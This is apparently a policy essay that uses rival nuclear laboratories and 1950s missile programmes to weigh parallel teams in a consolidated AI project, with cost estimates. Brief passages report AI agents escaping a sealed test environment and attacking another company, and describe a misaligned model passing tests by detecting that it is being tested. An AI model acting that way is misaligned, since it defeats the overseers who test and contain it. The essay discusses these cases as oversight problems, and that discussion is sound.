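The Manhattan Project is good evidence for parallel approaches but much weaker evidence for rival teams. Different companies ran the plants, but Groves could change what each plant did, and the gun and implosion groups both answered to Oppenheimer. When the plutonium gun failed, Oppenheimer could reassign physicists without having to persuade a competing laboratory to give up its design and lend them. The United States first set up a laboratory to compete with Los Alamos in 1952, at Livermore, California.

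Lenfle argues that this strategy requires a powerful central management that understands all the methods, sees how they could fit together and has the authority to move money and people. Groves and Oppenheimer were among the few who could fill this role, since wartime secrecy kept most staff from knowing what other sites were doing.

Yet the same leaders had underrated both methods that helped them in 1944. Implosion survived as a small group inside Los Alamos, and thermal diffusion survived because the Navy had its own budget and its own reasons to continue. If Groves had controlled all American nuclear research, Abelson might have had no thermal diffusion plant to show him. A consolidated AI project could easily lack an outsider like Abelson. Its director would have to keep a group working on less favored methods inside the project, as Oppenheimer did with implosion, and probably with more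 staff than he first gave it.

### Does the nuclear comparison mislead?

Some writers think policymakers should stop using the Manhattan Project as a guide to AI. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that comparisons with nuclear weapons fail because AI differs in who controls it and how securely it can be kept. An elected president, whom Congress can impeach, controls American nuclear weapons, whereas the heads of AI companies have no democratic mandate. Governments guard their warheads closely, but AI companies make money by distributing their models widely. Gibbons also thinks AI is harder to contain, citing the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a sealed test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face.

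A government-run project would address part of this objection, because it would answer to elected officials and could restrict who uses its models, but it would not make the models easier to contain. The other problems Gibbons describes have little to do with whether funding several methods at once helps.

The source of funding is a bigger difference for a project that has to close some of its teams. The historian Adam Tooze (2026) argues that today's AI race has a different political economy from the wartime project's, and in *Against historic normalization* he repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. Groves could abandon the plutonium gun without causing any shareholder a large loss. In the partnership that Harris and Harris propose, private investors would pay for the models and would probably fight a decision to close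 the team they had backed.

The most serious difference from an AI project is that the bomb had an agreed goal and a decisive test. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, while AI becomes more valuable by degrees. An AI project might therefore never reach a moment when one team has finished and the others can stop. Its researchers might not even agree on what would count as solving alignment.

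Testing was hard at Los Alamos too. Gillier and Lenfle (2019), in *Experimenting in the Unknown*, found that the implosion researchers lacked both the theory and the instruments they needed. The accelerator-made plutonium misled everyone because it differed from the reactor-made plutonium that would go into the bombs. But reactor-made plutonium behaved the same way whoever measured it, and nobody could mistake the desert test for a failure, since it released energy equal to about 20,000 tons of TNT. A misaligned model, by contrast, might pass its tests because it detects that it is being tested.

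That weakens the case for copying Groves and Oppenheimer. Suppose Los Alamos had been divided over whether plutonium would work in a gun-type bomb, and no measurement could settle the question before a bomb was dropped. Oppenheimer could still have moved the whole laboratory to one design in two weeks, but it could just as easily have been the wrong one. A director's power to reassign teams is most useful for problems with clear measurements, such as making training cheaper. An AI project would need better tests of alignment before it could safely concentrate its staff on one method.

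## What did a second weapons laboratory at Livermore add?

After the war, the civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over the Manhattan Project, and Los Alamos was the only laboratory that designed American nuclear weapons. In 1952 the AEC opened a second one at Livermore, California. The University of California managed both laboratories for the AEC, and they competed for about forty years. They are probably the closest historical parallel to rival teams inside a consolidated AI project.

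### Who wanted a second laboratory

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Edward Teller, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos during the war, thought the United States should respond by building a hydrogen bomb. This weapon uses a fission bomb to make hydrogen atoms fuse and can release hundreds of times as much energy as a fission bomb alone. President Truman approved the work in January 1950. Teller soon decided that Los Alamos was too slow and began lobbying for a second laboratory.

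Gordon Dean, the AEC's chairman, and Oppenheimer, who now led its scientific advisers, opposed Teller. They thought Los Alamos was making good progress and that a rival would take scarce physicists from it. Teller therefore looked for support outside the AEC. The Air Force backed him in late 1951. Its chief scientist, David Griggs, got him a meeting to brief the Secretary of Defense in March 1952, according to Physics and History's *The Second Weapons Lab* (2020). Teller also had allies in Congress.

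Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, made it easier for the AEC to agree to a second laboratory. In an interview for Web of Stories, Teller recalled that Lawrence encouraged him to argue for one and promised his full support. Lawrence was already using an old naval air station at Livermore to build a giant particle accelerator for making plutonium. The accelerator never ran well and the AEC cancelled it in August 1952, but by then there was a working site. Some of Lawrence's young physicists had also run a successful experiment at a Los Alamos bomb test in 1951. Dean and Oppenheimer both later testified that the site and these physicists had helped change their minds (Hacker, 1993, *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore*).

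Livermore opened on 2 September 1952 with 123 employees, a planned budget of $600,000 and no precise mission. The AEC expected it mostly to help Los Alamos with measurements and tests.

The AEC had final authority over American weapon design, much as the head of a consolidated AI project would have over frontier models. It resisted creating a rival to its own laboratory and agreed only under pressure from other powerful parts of the government. The head of an AI project would have the same reasons to resist, so the project's founders should probably require rival teams from the start.

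### Was Los Alamos slow?

On 28 May 1952, the day after the AEC took its first formal step towards the new laboratory, the physicist Hans Bethe finished a secret memorandum defending Los Alamos. Bethe had led its theory division during the war and still consulted there, but he had also been Teller's friend for 25 years.

In *Memorandum on the History of Thermonuclear Program*, Bethe (1952) argued that the delay came from physics. Under the 1946 plan, a fission bomb would ignite a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, and the reaction would spread through a large supply of liquid deuterium. In 1950 Stanislaw Ulam calculated that this would take far more tritium than Teller had estimated. He and Enrico Fermi then found that the reaction probably wouldn't spread through pure deuterium. A workable design appeared only in early 1951, after Ulam suggested using a fission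 bomb to compress other material and Teller saw how to apply this to fusion fuel. Bethe called the invention largely accidental and thought harder work probably couldn't have produced it sooner.

Los Alamos then proposed testing it in November 1952, but Teller wanted the test four to six months earlier. In March 1952 an unforeseen problem forced a major redesign, which came just early enough to keep the November date. Bethe concluded that a test on Teller's schedule would very probably have failed.

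Los Alamos exploded the first hydrogen bomb on 1 November 1952, two months after Livermore opened. Washington Monthly credits competition between the two laboratories with producing the bomb sooner, but the dates make that hard to believe unless the threat of a rival hurried Los Alamos. The argument continued for years. When a 1954 book by James Shepley and Clay Blair renewed the accusations, Los Alamos director Norris Bradbury said they came from people who could not know the classified facts. Los Alamos Science (1983) reprinted his statement. Bethe called the book's account "entirely distorted" in *Comments on The History of the H-Bomb*.

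Bethe's memorandum gives some support for a second group. He wrote that the 1950 calculations would have led nearly every scientist to give up, and that only Teller's persistent belief led to the new design. He also thought another competent laboratory should help Los Alamos develop the weapon further. The evidence that Los Alamos wasted time is weak, but the episode shows the value of someone who keeps working on an idea after the experts have good reason to drop it.

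### What kept the laboratories different

The two laboratories developed different strategies, although they had the same mission and owner and could easily have designed the same bombs. *Warhead politics* (Francis 1995), a doctoral thesis at MIT, attributes the difference to an informal rule against duplication, military demand, congressional support for competition, and Livermore's position as the second laboratory.

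Under the rule against duplication, Livermore could not justify its budget by copying Los Alamos. Herbert York, its first director, wanted a "new ideas" laboratory. According to Hacker, its novice designers began by reworking ideas that Los Alamos had passed over.

Military demand gave them a use for those ideas. Los Alamos was busy with large hydrogen bombs for the Air Force, according to a history by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The Army wanted nuclear shells between 8 and 11 inches across, so Livermore specialised in small weapons. Because the Army, Navy and Air Force had different needs, a design that didn't suit one might suit another.

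Support in Congress probably mattered most in the early years, when Livermore had no results to justify its funding. Los Alamos had almost a decade's head start on conventional designs, so Livermore had little chance of winning with a slightly better one and more reason to try riskier ideas.

A consolidated AI project could easily adopt a rule against duplication, but the other conditions would be harder to reproduce. If one office funds both teams and is the only customer for their models, both teams will try to build what that office likes. Giving several departments money to order their own models would come closer to what Livermore had.

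### Failed tests and the Polaris warhead

Livermore's first test, named Ruth, took place in Nevada on 31 March 1953. The explosion was so weak that it left more than half of the 300-foot steel tower holding the device standing. A second test, Ray, failed eleven days later. In 1954 the laboratory's first hydrogen bomb produced a tenth of the energy its designers expected. *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory* (Bartman, 2023), an article in a Los Alamos magazine, reports that Los Alamos scientists were gleeful about the first two failures.

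The AEC kept Livermore open. Before any of the laboratory's designs had worked, its staff had passed 1,000 and its budget had doubled in a year to $14 million. Its fission designs began to succeed in 1955 and its hydrogen bombs in 1956. If the AEC had kept only the better of the two laboratories in 1954, it would have closed Livermore.

Livermore's greatest success began that summer at a Navy conference. The Navy was planning submarines that would each carry four 80-ton missiles, because existing hydrogen warheads were too heavy for smaller missiles. Teller promised that within five years there would be a one-megaton warhead light enough for a much smaller missile. As he remembered it, everyone else there, including the people from Los Alamos, said nobody could do this in the near future. The Navy gave Livermore the job in June 1957 and received its first 16 warheads in July 1960. That November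 the submarine George Washington went on patrol with 16 of the new Polaris missiles.

The warhead had a serious weakness, a safety device that could corrode and jam. The United States stopped nuclear testing from November 1958 until September 1961, so the designers had to finish their work without exploding the final version. *A Short History of the Laboratory at Livermore* (Science & Technology Review, 1998) describes how they relied heavily on computer models. In 1962 a submarine fired a Polaris missile with a live warhead, which exploded as planned. Engineers later found the flaw in the safety device, and by the mid-1960s they feared that many of the warheads at sea would not have exploded. The problem went unnoticed at first partly because one successful test gave little evidence of how the other warheads would age.

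The two laboratories held more than 50 formal design competitions during the Cold War. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) credits these competitions with large reductions in the size and weight of hydrogen bombs, and with safety improvements such as an explosive that is much harder to set off by accident. In the competition for the W88, a late Cold War warhead for submarine missiles, both laboratories made their designs notably smaller. The study relied on its committee members' experience and on discussions with laboratory experts, so its praise is well informed but comes partly from insiders.

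### Rivals as reviewers

During the Cold War the laboratories competed to design better warheads much more than they looked for mistakes in each other's designs. Their reviews of each other's work were occasional and informal, and often followed a failed test. Designers learned whether they were right mainly by exploding the device, and the United States carried out 1,032 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992.

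The best-known case of one laboratory successfully checking the other's work was that of the X-ray laser. In the 1980s Livermore researchers thought a nuclear explosion in space could power laser beams strong enough to destroy missiles in flight. Teller promoted the idea vigorously, and it became closely associated with the missile defence programme that President Reagan launched in 1983. According to the National Academies, Los Alamos scientists showed that the concept was infeasible.

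People inside Livermore had doubts too, but found it harder to be heard. Roy Woodruff, who ran its weapons programme, thought Teller was exaggerating the laser's progress to the White House. Livermore's director did not let him send a correction, and Woodruff resigned from his post in 1985. The director had no such power over scientists at Los Alamos. Teller's bold promise to the Navy in 1956 had proved right, but his later one about the laser was wrong. A second team that has to stand out may make both sound and unsound promises, and someone outside the team has to judge which are sound.

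The W88 is a less clear case. At the end of the Cold War, Livermore scientists reviewed the Los Alamos design, judged it unsafe and advised against building it. Washington Monthly reports that they were wrong and that Los Alamos took the review as an insult. But in December 1990 an outside panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell also raised concerns with Congress about the warhead's ordinary high explosive and how close it sat to the missile's fuel. The Navy kept the warhead. A nuclear test can show that a warhead explodes when it should, but it provides much less evidence about what would happen in a rare accident, so a rival's safety warning can be difficult to confirm or dismiss.

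These two cases are too few to estimate how often a rival's criticism is right, but they show that a rival gives outsiders a second source of information. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson told Washington Monthly that when he wanted to know what was wrong with a big machine at one laboratory, he asked people at the other.

### Review after 1992

After the United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, the laboratories had to judge ageing warheads without setting any off, so their reviews of each other's work became much more important. Teams from each laboratory now examine design problems at the other every year, and each laboratory uses the results in its annual assessment of its own weapons.

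Each laboratory also writes its own computer codes for simulating an explosion. Mark Herrmann, who directed weapons physics at Livermore, told Bartman that this was an explicit decision, because different codes have different strengths and weaknesses. If the laboratories shared a code, a flaw in it would cause errors at both.

The two laboratories are less independent in other ways. When Bartman wrote, they shared a supercomputer at Livermore, and Livermore relied on Los Alamos for detonators and plutonium parts. Both also check their codes against data from the same old tests, so an error in the data could mislead both.

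A National Academies committee found that these reviews were healthy and increased confidence in the weapons, but did not consider them a substitute for tests. It also found that, outside major assessments, neither laboratory had written rules for when a review was necessary or what to do about its findings. The committee recommended that both laboratories keep the ability to design weapons independently, so that each could continue to criticise the other competently. That ability was in doubt because the laboratories had held no full design competition after 1992, and a more limited contest over the Reliable Replacement Warhead had caused deep resentment.

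The period after 1992 is more relevant to an AI project than the Polaris years, because an AI project would also lack a decisive test. The weapons laboratories could compare their models with the results of more than a thousand explosions, but nobody has a comparable record for AI systems much more capable than people.

### The case against a second laboratory

Critics argue that competition between the laboratories made the arms race worse. Francis said this competition drove innovation in nuclear weapons as much as competition with the Soviet Union did, according to *Laid-Back in the Lab, Maybe, but They Spurred the Weapons Race*, a New York Times article reposted by Philosophy of Science Portal (2011). In *Eternal Hunger*, a student research paper, Zupo (2025) argues that Livermore depended on new weapons for its funding and therefore sought influence over nuclear policy. Zupo acknowledges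 that he could not apply the usual tests for causation, so his paper is better evidence of a motive than of an effect.

The Navy conference supports part of the criticism. The Navy had accepted heavy missiles until Teller offered it something better, so the laboratory helped create the demand it then met. But missiles on hidden submarines were harder to destroy in a surprise attack, which gave both sides less reason to strike first. New weapons from the rivalry could therefore make war more or less likely. A similar worry for AI is that two teams competing on capability will probably reach dangerous capabilities sooner than one would.

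The second laboratory also became expensive. The figures below are in the prices of each year; consumer prices roughly tripled between 1971 and 1988.

| Year | Employees | Annual budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1952 | 123 | $0.6 million (planned) |
| 1954 | More than 1,000 | $14 million |
| 1958 | 3,000 | $55 million |
| 1971 | 5,300 | $129 million |
| 1988 | 8,200 | $896 million |

These budgets overstate what competition in weapon design cost, because Livermore also worked on fusion energy, biology and other subjects. But they show how a small second team can become a large permanent institution. Washington Monthly reported that some members of a federal task force privately favoured merging the laboratories, which would almost certainly mean closing Livermore. They expected a merger to save money, improve security and reduce "make-work" for weapons scientists.

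The hardest objection to answer is that nobody knows what Los Alamos would have done alone. It had worked on competing designs, the gun and implosion bombs, before Livermore existed, and it might have set up its own group for small warheads once the Navy asked for one. Britain tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957 with a single weapon-design laboratory. The case for Livermore depends mostly on timing. Its designers accepted the Polaris job when Los Alamos reportedly thought it impossible in the near future, and they delivered the warhead in about three years. That is good evidence that the second laboratory helped with one important weapon, but much weaker evidence that forty years of competition were worthwhile.

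### The Soviet second laboratory

The Soviet Union made a similar choice. Its first weapons laboratory was at Sarov, a closed town east of Moscow, and in 1955 it opened a second in the Urals, at what is now Snezhinsk. Soviet leaders wanted a reserve in case an attack destroyed Sarov, and they also wanted Sarov to have some competition. Like Livermore, the new laboratory later specialised in small warheads, including some for artillery and submarines.

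In both countries, the first full hydrogen bomb came from the original laboratory. Los Alamos developed the American one, and Sarov developed the Soviet one, which was tested in November 1955. The second laboratory was more useful after this breakthrough, when there were many possible ways to develop the new weapon.

The Soviet case suggests that a rival laboratory doesn't need a legislature to protect it, since one ministry controlled both Soviet laboratories. It is weaker evidence that two laboratories are better than one, because Soviet leaders knew about Livermore and may partly have been copying it. They also staffed Snezhinsk largely from Sarov, including its first scientific director, Kirill Shchelkin. Its designers therefore began with more training and assumptions in common with Sarov than Livermore's designers, most of whom came from Berkeley, had with Los Alamos.

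### What made the rivalry informative

The National Academies' explanation for the success of American weapon design includes skilled staff at both laboratories, different technical approaches, and nuclear tests.

Livermore took years to become as skilled as Los Alamos, needing about three to produce successful designs and almost five to win the Polaris contract. In 1953 a Livermore failure might have meant that an idea was bad or only that the designers were inexperienced, so comparing the two laboratories' results was a poor way to judge which approach was better. An AI project that expects to build very powerful systems within two or three years could not rely on a new team catching up in time. It might not have to, because a merger of today's companies would begin with several experienced teams. Keeping two or three of them separate would be much faster than combining them all and creating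 a rival later.

The two laboratories could learn from each other because they took different approaches. When Livermore produced a smaller warhead, Los Alamos designers knew they had missed a possibility. Two AI teams that use the same training methods and safety tests would learn much less from comparing their results, even if both teams were excellent.

Until 1992, a nuclear test could also settle many of the two laboratories' disagreements. Livermore's Ruth test left most of its tower standing, so nobody there could claim that the device had worked. If one AI team says that another's model is deceptive, the other team can reply that the test is flawed, and both may have good arguments. The project would then need some other way to find out who is right.

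## Did rival missile programmes in the 1950s produce diversity or duplication?

While Livermore and Los Alamos competed over warheads, the US Army, Navy and Air Force competed over the missiles to carry them. All three services answered to the Secretary of Defense and drew on one defence budget. The Air Force's Thor and the Army's Jupiter were much the same weapon, but the Navy's Polaris used a different kind of fuel and was launched from submarines.

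### Why three services built missiles

In February 1955 a committee led by James Killian, the president of MIT, advised President Eisenhower to develop missiles with a range of 1,500 miles. The committee believed that the Soviet Union was already developing such a missile. American missiles with that range could reach Soviet targets from bases in Europe or ships off the Soviet coast. By autumn all three services had asked to build them, according to *Jupiter (SM-78/PGM-19A)* (1996), a chapter of a missile history.

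Each service had a military argument for controlling missiles. The Air Force flew the long-range bombers and thought any weapon able to reach Soviet cities should belong to it. The Army saw missiles as longer-range artillery, and it employed Wernher von Braun's experienced rocket team at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama. The Navy wanted a nuclear role for its ships. Whichever service won the missile would also get the funding for it. *Whose Role is it Anyway?*, a master's thesis by an Army major (Deveraux, 2021), quotes a 1962 Army report that described the services as "bidders". Deveraux blames the rivalry on the Pentagon's vague agreements of 1950 and 1954 about who could develop which missiles.

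The heads of the services couldn't agree on which service should get the new missile. In November 1955 the Secretary of Defense, Charles Wilson, approved two programmes. The Air Force would develop Thor, a land-based missile, and the Army and Navy would jointly develop Jupiter, for use on land and on ships.

In April 1956 General Maxwell Taylor, the Army's chief of staff, told Eisenhower that the Army had no clear proposals for using Jupiter. That November, Wilson ruled that only the Air Force would operate land-based missiles of this range and limited the Army to missiles with a range of 200 miles. The Navy was leaving the Jupiter programme at about the same time. Wilson's department still let the Army continue building Jupiter in case Thor ran into trouble, although only the Air Force would be allowed to operate it.

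### Thor and Jupiter

| | Thor | Jupiter | Polaris |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Air Force | Army, at first with the Navy | Navy |
| Launched from | Fixed sites on land | Fixed sites on land | Submarines |
| Propellant | Kerosene and liquid oxygen | Kerosene and liquid oxygen | Solid fuel |
| Main engine | Rocketdyne | Rocketdyne | Solid-fuel motors from other makers |
| Deployment | 60 in Britain, until 1963 | 30 in Italy and 15 in Turkey, until 1963 | US submarines from 1960 to 1981, in three versions |

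The first Thor missile fell back onto its launch pad and exploded in January 1957. A safety officer destroyed the second because a wrongly wired console showed it heading inland. The third blew up before launch. Thor first flew successfully in September, and four of its nine launches that year succeeded. Jupiter lost its first two missiles but succeeded on its third attempt, in May 1957.

Much of the difference came from testing on the ground. The Army fired each Jupiter's engine for a full-length run before sending the missile to the launch site, while the Air Force usually fired Thor's for 5 to 15 seconds on the pad. Thor did improve, and the Federation of American Scientists' *The 6555th, Chapter III, Section 4* reports that 11 of 14 Thors met their objectives in the last half of 1959.

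The Army's own count of Jupiter's successes should be treated with caution. According to *History*, an account of the programme drawn from Army files, 22 of the 29 development flights succeeded, five partly succeeded and only two failed. Yet four of the first eight missiles broke up or lost power in flight. Whoever chooses between rival teams should define success before the tests begin and shouldn't leave the scoring to the teams.

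In August 1957 Wilson told a committee of three to merge Thor and Jupiter into a single missile. Time reported that two of the members were General John Medaris, who ran the Army's programme, and General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's. Their staffs produced thousands of pages comparing the missiles, and the 15 September deadline passed without a decision. Supporters of each service also argued in public. The two missiles had the same range, the same propellants and nearly the same engine, so it is hard to accept the claim in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Missile Hoax* that they were not competing approaches to the same weapon.

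Then the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October. Six days later Eisenhower ordered both Thor and Jupiter into full production. Cancelling either missile would also have eliminated jobs at Douglas, which built Thor, or at Chrysler, which built Jupiter. By the time the missiles reached Europe, the Air Force was close to having intercontinental missiles that could reach the Soviet Union from American soil. Thor and Jupiter were both out of service by the end of 1963.

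### The engine they shared

Thor and Jupiter both used versions of an engine that Rocketdyne had developed for Atlas, the Air Force's first intercontinental missile. Four missile programmes needed engines from Rocketdyne, and the Air Force ran three of them. According to *History*, the Army had less control over the engine than over almost any other part of Jupiter. It even had to buy its engines through the Air Force office that managed Thor.

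The weak part was the turbopump, which forces fuel and liquid oxygen into the engine at high speed. Its lubricating oil foamed in the thin air at high altitude, and vibration could shake the bearings out of place, which made the pump seize.

In October 1957 a Thor exploded more than two minutes into its flight, but it carried too few instruments for engineers to find out why. Two Jupiters lost power in November and December, and the Army traced the failures to the pump. It stopped flying Jupiter for five months and fitted redesigned pumps to all its missiles. No Jupiter failed because of the pump after that.

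Schriever didn't want to delay Thor and Atlas by sending them back to the factory. His engineers changed the oil and pressurised the gearboxes in the field, but left the old bearing retainers in place. In April 1958 a pump failure destroyed another Thor, and engineers concluded that the same problem had probably caused the October explosion. On 17 August a Thor carrying the first American Moon probe exploded 74 seconds after launch. Investigators found that a bearing in the pump's gearbox had seized, according to This Day in Aviation. After a similar Atlas failure in September, the Air Force finally replaced the pumps in all its missiles.

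The same pump therefore caused failures in both rival programmes and in Atlas. If Rocketdyne had been unable to fix it, having both Thor and Jupiter would have given no protection. But the second programme was still useful as a check, because the Army tested more thoroughly, diagnosed the fault sooner and showed that a full repair worked. The Air Force knew about the problem and had a partial remedy within months, but it kept flying the old bearings because it was in a hurry, which shows that sharing a finding with a rival doesn't help much if the rival thinks it has no time to act on it.

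### Why Polaris was different

The Navy started out sharing a missile, Jupiter, with the Army. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Selling a Strategy*, Admiral Arleigh Burke, the Navy's chief, joined the Army's programme partly because the partnership made it easier to get money from Congress. The two services struggled to agree on the missile's size. The Army had planned one more than 90 feet long and the Navy wanted one of 50 feet, so they settled on about 60 feet and made it wider. Jupiter kept this squat shape after the Navy left, although it never went to sea.

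The bigger difficulty was the fuel. Liquid oxygen boils at about -183°C and makes almost anything near it burn fiercely, so keeping tonnes of it inside a submarine was dangerous. Solid fuel was much safer to store, but in 1955 no solid-fuel rocket could carry the heavy warheads far enough. Given the summer 1956 forecast of lighter warheads, which led to Livermore's Polaris contract, engineers thought a solid-fuel missile might weigh about 30,000 pounds, compared with 160,000 for the submarine version of Jupiter. By the end of the year the Navy had left the Jupiter programme to build Polaris.

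Polaris burned solid fuel and had no turbopump, so it could not fail because of Rocketdyne's turbopump bearings. Its first test missiles did fail in late 1958 and early 1959, but for different reasons. That independence made Polaris a much better hedge against trouble with Thor than Jupiter was, for the Pentagon as a whole.

The variety came from the separate services, not from parallel work inside the Polaris programme. *Using design theory to characterize various forms of breakthrough R&D projects and their management* (Lenfle, Le Masson and Weil, 2014) contrasts Polaris, whose managers concentrated on controlling the design process, with the Manhattan Project, whose leaders explored several solutions at once. A team fully committed to one method can still add variety to a larger project if the other teams are committed to different methods.

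### Options or waste?

In *The Politics of Weapons Innovation*, a book about the Thor-Jupiter dispute, Michael Armacost argued that duplicate programmes may be justified when a technical problem urgently needs a solution, because they speed up learning. Deveraux also quotes the historian Gates Brown, who thought the competition improved the American missiles.

The rivalry also gave the government unplanned options. The Army built a long-range rocket called Jupiter C from its older Redstone missile to test nose cones for Jupiter. When the Navy's Vanguard rocket exploded during a satellite launch in December 1957, the Army had a modified Jupiter C ready, which put the first American satellite into orbit on 31 January 1958. Thor became the first stage of a family of space rockets that flew for decades.

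The argument against building both Thor and Jupiter is that the United States paid twice for nearly the same weapon. The Army's early plan put the cost of the Jupiter programme at $452 million, *History* reports. The Air Force's Matador and the Navy's Regulus also had practically the same range, speed and explosive power, and each cost $200 million to develop, according to Time's *The Big Miss in Missiles Interservice Rivalry Is Costly*. A former Pentagon research chief told the magazine that it had been all but impossible to get the two services to share one missile.

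Deveraux adds that spending on missiles left the services less money for other equipment. In 1957 nearly half of the Army's research and development money went on missiles and nuclear weapons, and only 4.5% on new vehicles. He also notes that missiles took 20% of the defence budget in 1955 and 1956, twice the share Wilson thought the country could sustain. But the 20% covers missiles of every kind, including ones that duplicated nothing, so we can infer little from it about what the rivalry itself cost.

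Both verdicts are partly right because they fit different stages. In 1955 nobody knew whether either team could build a missile with this range, and Jupiter was reasonable, if imperfect, insurance. By October 1957 both missiles had flown successfully. The RAND economists would have told the Pentagon to choose one at about this point, before the largest bills arrived. Instead, the government put both into production and paid for two sets of factories, training courses and launch equipment to do one job for a few years.

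### The Soviet race to the Moon

The Soviet programme to land people on the Moon shows that rivals can take different approaches and still fail. Its design bureaus were state organisations, but their chief designers competed fiercely for money and political favour. In the early 1960s three of them, Sergei Korolev, Vladimir Chelomei and Mikhail Yangel, each proposed a giant rocket. The government did not approve a landing until August 1964, more than three years after President Kennedy committed the United States to one. It then gave the landing to Korolev and a separate flight around the Moon to Chelomei, who kept promoting his own landing rocket for years.

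Korolev had also fallen out with Valentin Glushko, the country's leading designer of rocket engines. Glushko wanted propellants that could be stored at ordinary temperatures and would ignite on contact with each other. Korolev thought them too poisonous for a rocket carrying people and insisted on kerosene and liquid oxygen. Neither gave way, and no official forced a settlement, so Korolev turned to Nikolai Kuznetsov, whose bureau had mostly designed aircraft engines. Kuznetsov's engines were small, so the first stage of Korolev's rocket, the N1, needed 30 of them. The programme never built a stand for test-firing the whole stage. All four N1 flights, between 1969 and 1972, failed while the first stage was still burning.

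Even without the feuds, a unified Soviet programme might well have lost the race, because the Soviet Union spent less than the United States and started later, and Korolev died in 1966. Still, dividing a small budget among several bureaus made it less likely that any of them would finish. The Soviet leadership had the formal power to choose between them but did not do so promptly, so putting one authority over a consolidated AI project would not guarantee timely decisions.

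### When rivals produce variety

The American cases suggest that rivals under one authority duplicate each other's work when they build to the same specification, and differ when their tasks, users or physical principles differ. Thor and Jupiter had to send a similar warhead the same distance from land as soon as possible, so both teams bought the engine that was closest to ready. The Navy had to keep its missile inside a submarine, which gave it a strong reason to give up liquid fuel.

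Three missiles are not much evidence for a general rule. Having a different task was not enough by itself to produce a different design, since the Navy spent a year on a liquid-fuel missile before lighter warheads made another choice practical. The Soviet case also suggests that each approach needs enough money to be tested properly, and that someone has to drop the weaker ones in time.

The rule also creates a problem for hedging, because if two teams have completely different tasks, one team's success can't make up for the other's failure. Polaris avoided this because it served the same broad purpose as Thor and Jupiter, threatening Soviet targets from within about 1,500 miles, but under conditions that made copying them unattractive. A consolidated AI project could try to create such conditions deliberately by giving two teams the same goal but forbidding one from using the training method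 the other depends on. The restricted team would probably make slower progress at first, so the project would have to judge it by whether its method might work if the other failed, as well as by its early results.

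## Which parts of an AI project could rival teams run, and what would it cost?

If one team is forbidden to use its rival's training method, the extra cost might be a few salaries or billions of dollars a year, depending on how early in development the teams' work divides. Developers gather data, pretrain a model on it, train the model further to shape its behaviour, test it and deploy it. They do safety research throughout.

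The leading companies' accounts give an idea of what a complete second team would cost. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, according to figures from its audited accounts published in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026). *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (Jacobs) reports that $19.2 billion of this went on research and development, up from $7.8 billion in 2024. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing in 2025, more than half of its operating expenses, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. It spent another $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.9 billion of that paid for training, research and the company's own use of its models.

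None of these figures prices data, safety research or testing separately, so the cost of duplicating those stages is partly guesswork.

### What a second team would duplicate

Developers collect text, computer code and images, remove duplicates and low-quality material, and have existing models write extra training examples. A second team could use the same raw collection at almost no cost. If the project wanted the two models to make different mistakes, the second team would need its own filters and model-written examples, because a shared filter that removed something useful would remove it from both models' training data.

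In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across this collection by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, on thousands of chips over several months. The final run that produces a released model accounts for a small part of a developer's spending on computing for research and development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on such computing in 2024, with only about $500 million going to final runs, including the later training for behaviour. Final runs made up 12% of the spending at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. The rest went to smaller trial runs, artificial data, basic research and models that the companies never released.

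If Anthropic spends similar shares, its final runs cost roughly $0.6 billion to $1.3 billion in the first half of 2026. A large project could afford that twice. Repeating all the experiments would cost several times more, but a second team that relies on its rival's findings about what works will probably build much the same model.

After pretraining, developers train the model on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people, other models or automatic tests rate highly. Several teams can start from copies of one pretrained model, so the project can get models that behave differently without paying for pretraining again, but every copy inherits whatever went wrong in pretraining. Reinforcement learning on long tasks can be expensive, so a second team at this stage is cheap only if it sticks to shorter training.

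Safety research needs skilled people and many small experiments. For *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) paid experienced researchers $150 an hour. At that rate, 50 people working 2,000 hours a year would cost $15 million, less than a thousandth of OpenAI's research and development spending in 2025. Frontier laboratories pay much more, and their researchers also need chips, but even at ten times the cost, a second safety team would take less than 1% of that spending. Finding 50 good people would be harder than paying them. A rival testing team would cost similarly little, because testers need access to a model but don't have to build one.

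Deployment means running the model for its users. OpenAI's cost of revenue, which includes deployment, was $7.5 billion in 2025, and Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026. Running two systems would not double these costs, because each request goes to only one of them. The extra cost comes from maintaining and monitoring the second system, and from spare capacity. If half of a government runs on each model and one has to be withdrawn, the other suddenly needs twice as many chips. To keep every department working, the project must hold those chips in reserve or take them from research.

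### What splitting the chips does to the schedule

A project can't get a second set of chips quickly, even if it has the money. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that a data centre drawing a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build. A project that sets up a second full team sooner than that will mostly have to take computing power from the first.

Suppose the computing power used in frontier training grows by a factor g each year. An undivided project has an amount C today. After t years, each of n equal teams has C × g^t / n, which equals C when g^t = n. Each team therefore reaches any given level later than the undivided project by

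ln(n) / ln(g) years.

Epoch AI estimates that g has been about 5 since 2020. At that value, two teams would each run about five months late, and three teams would each run about eight months late. The table shows the delay for other values of g.

| Assumed growth each year | Two teams | Three teams | Four teams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
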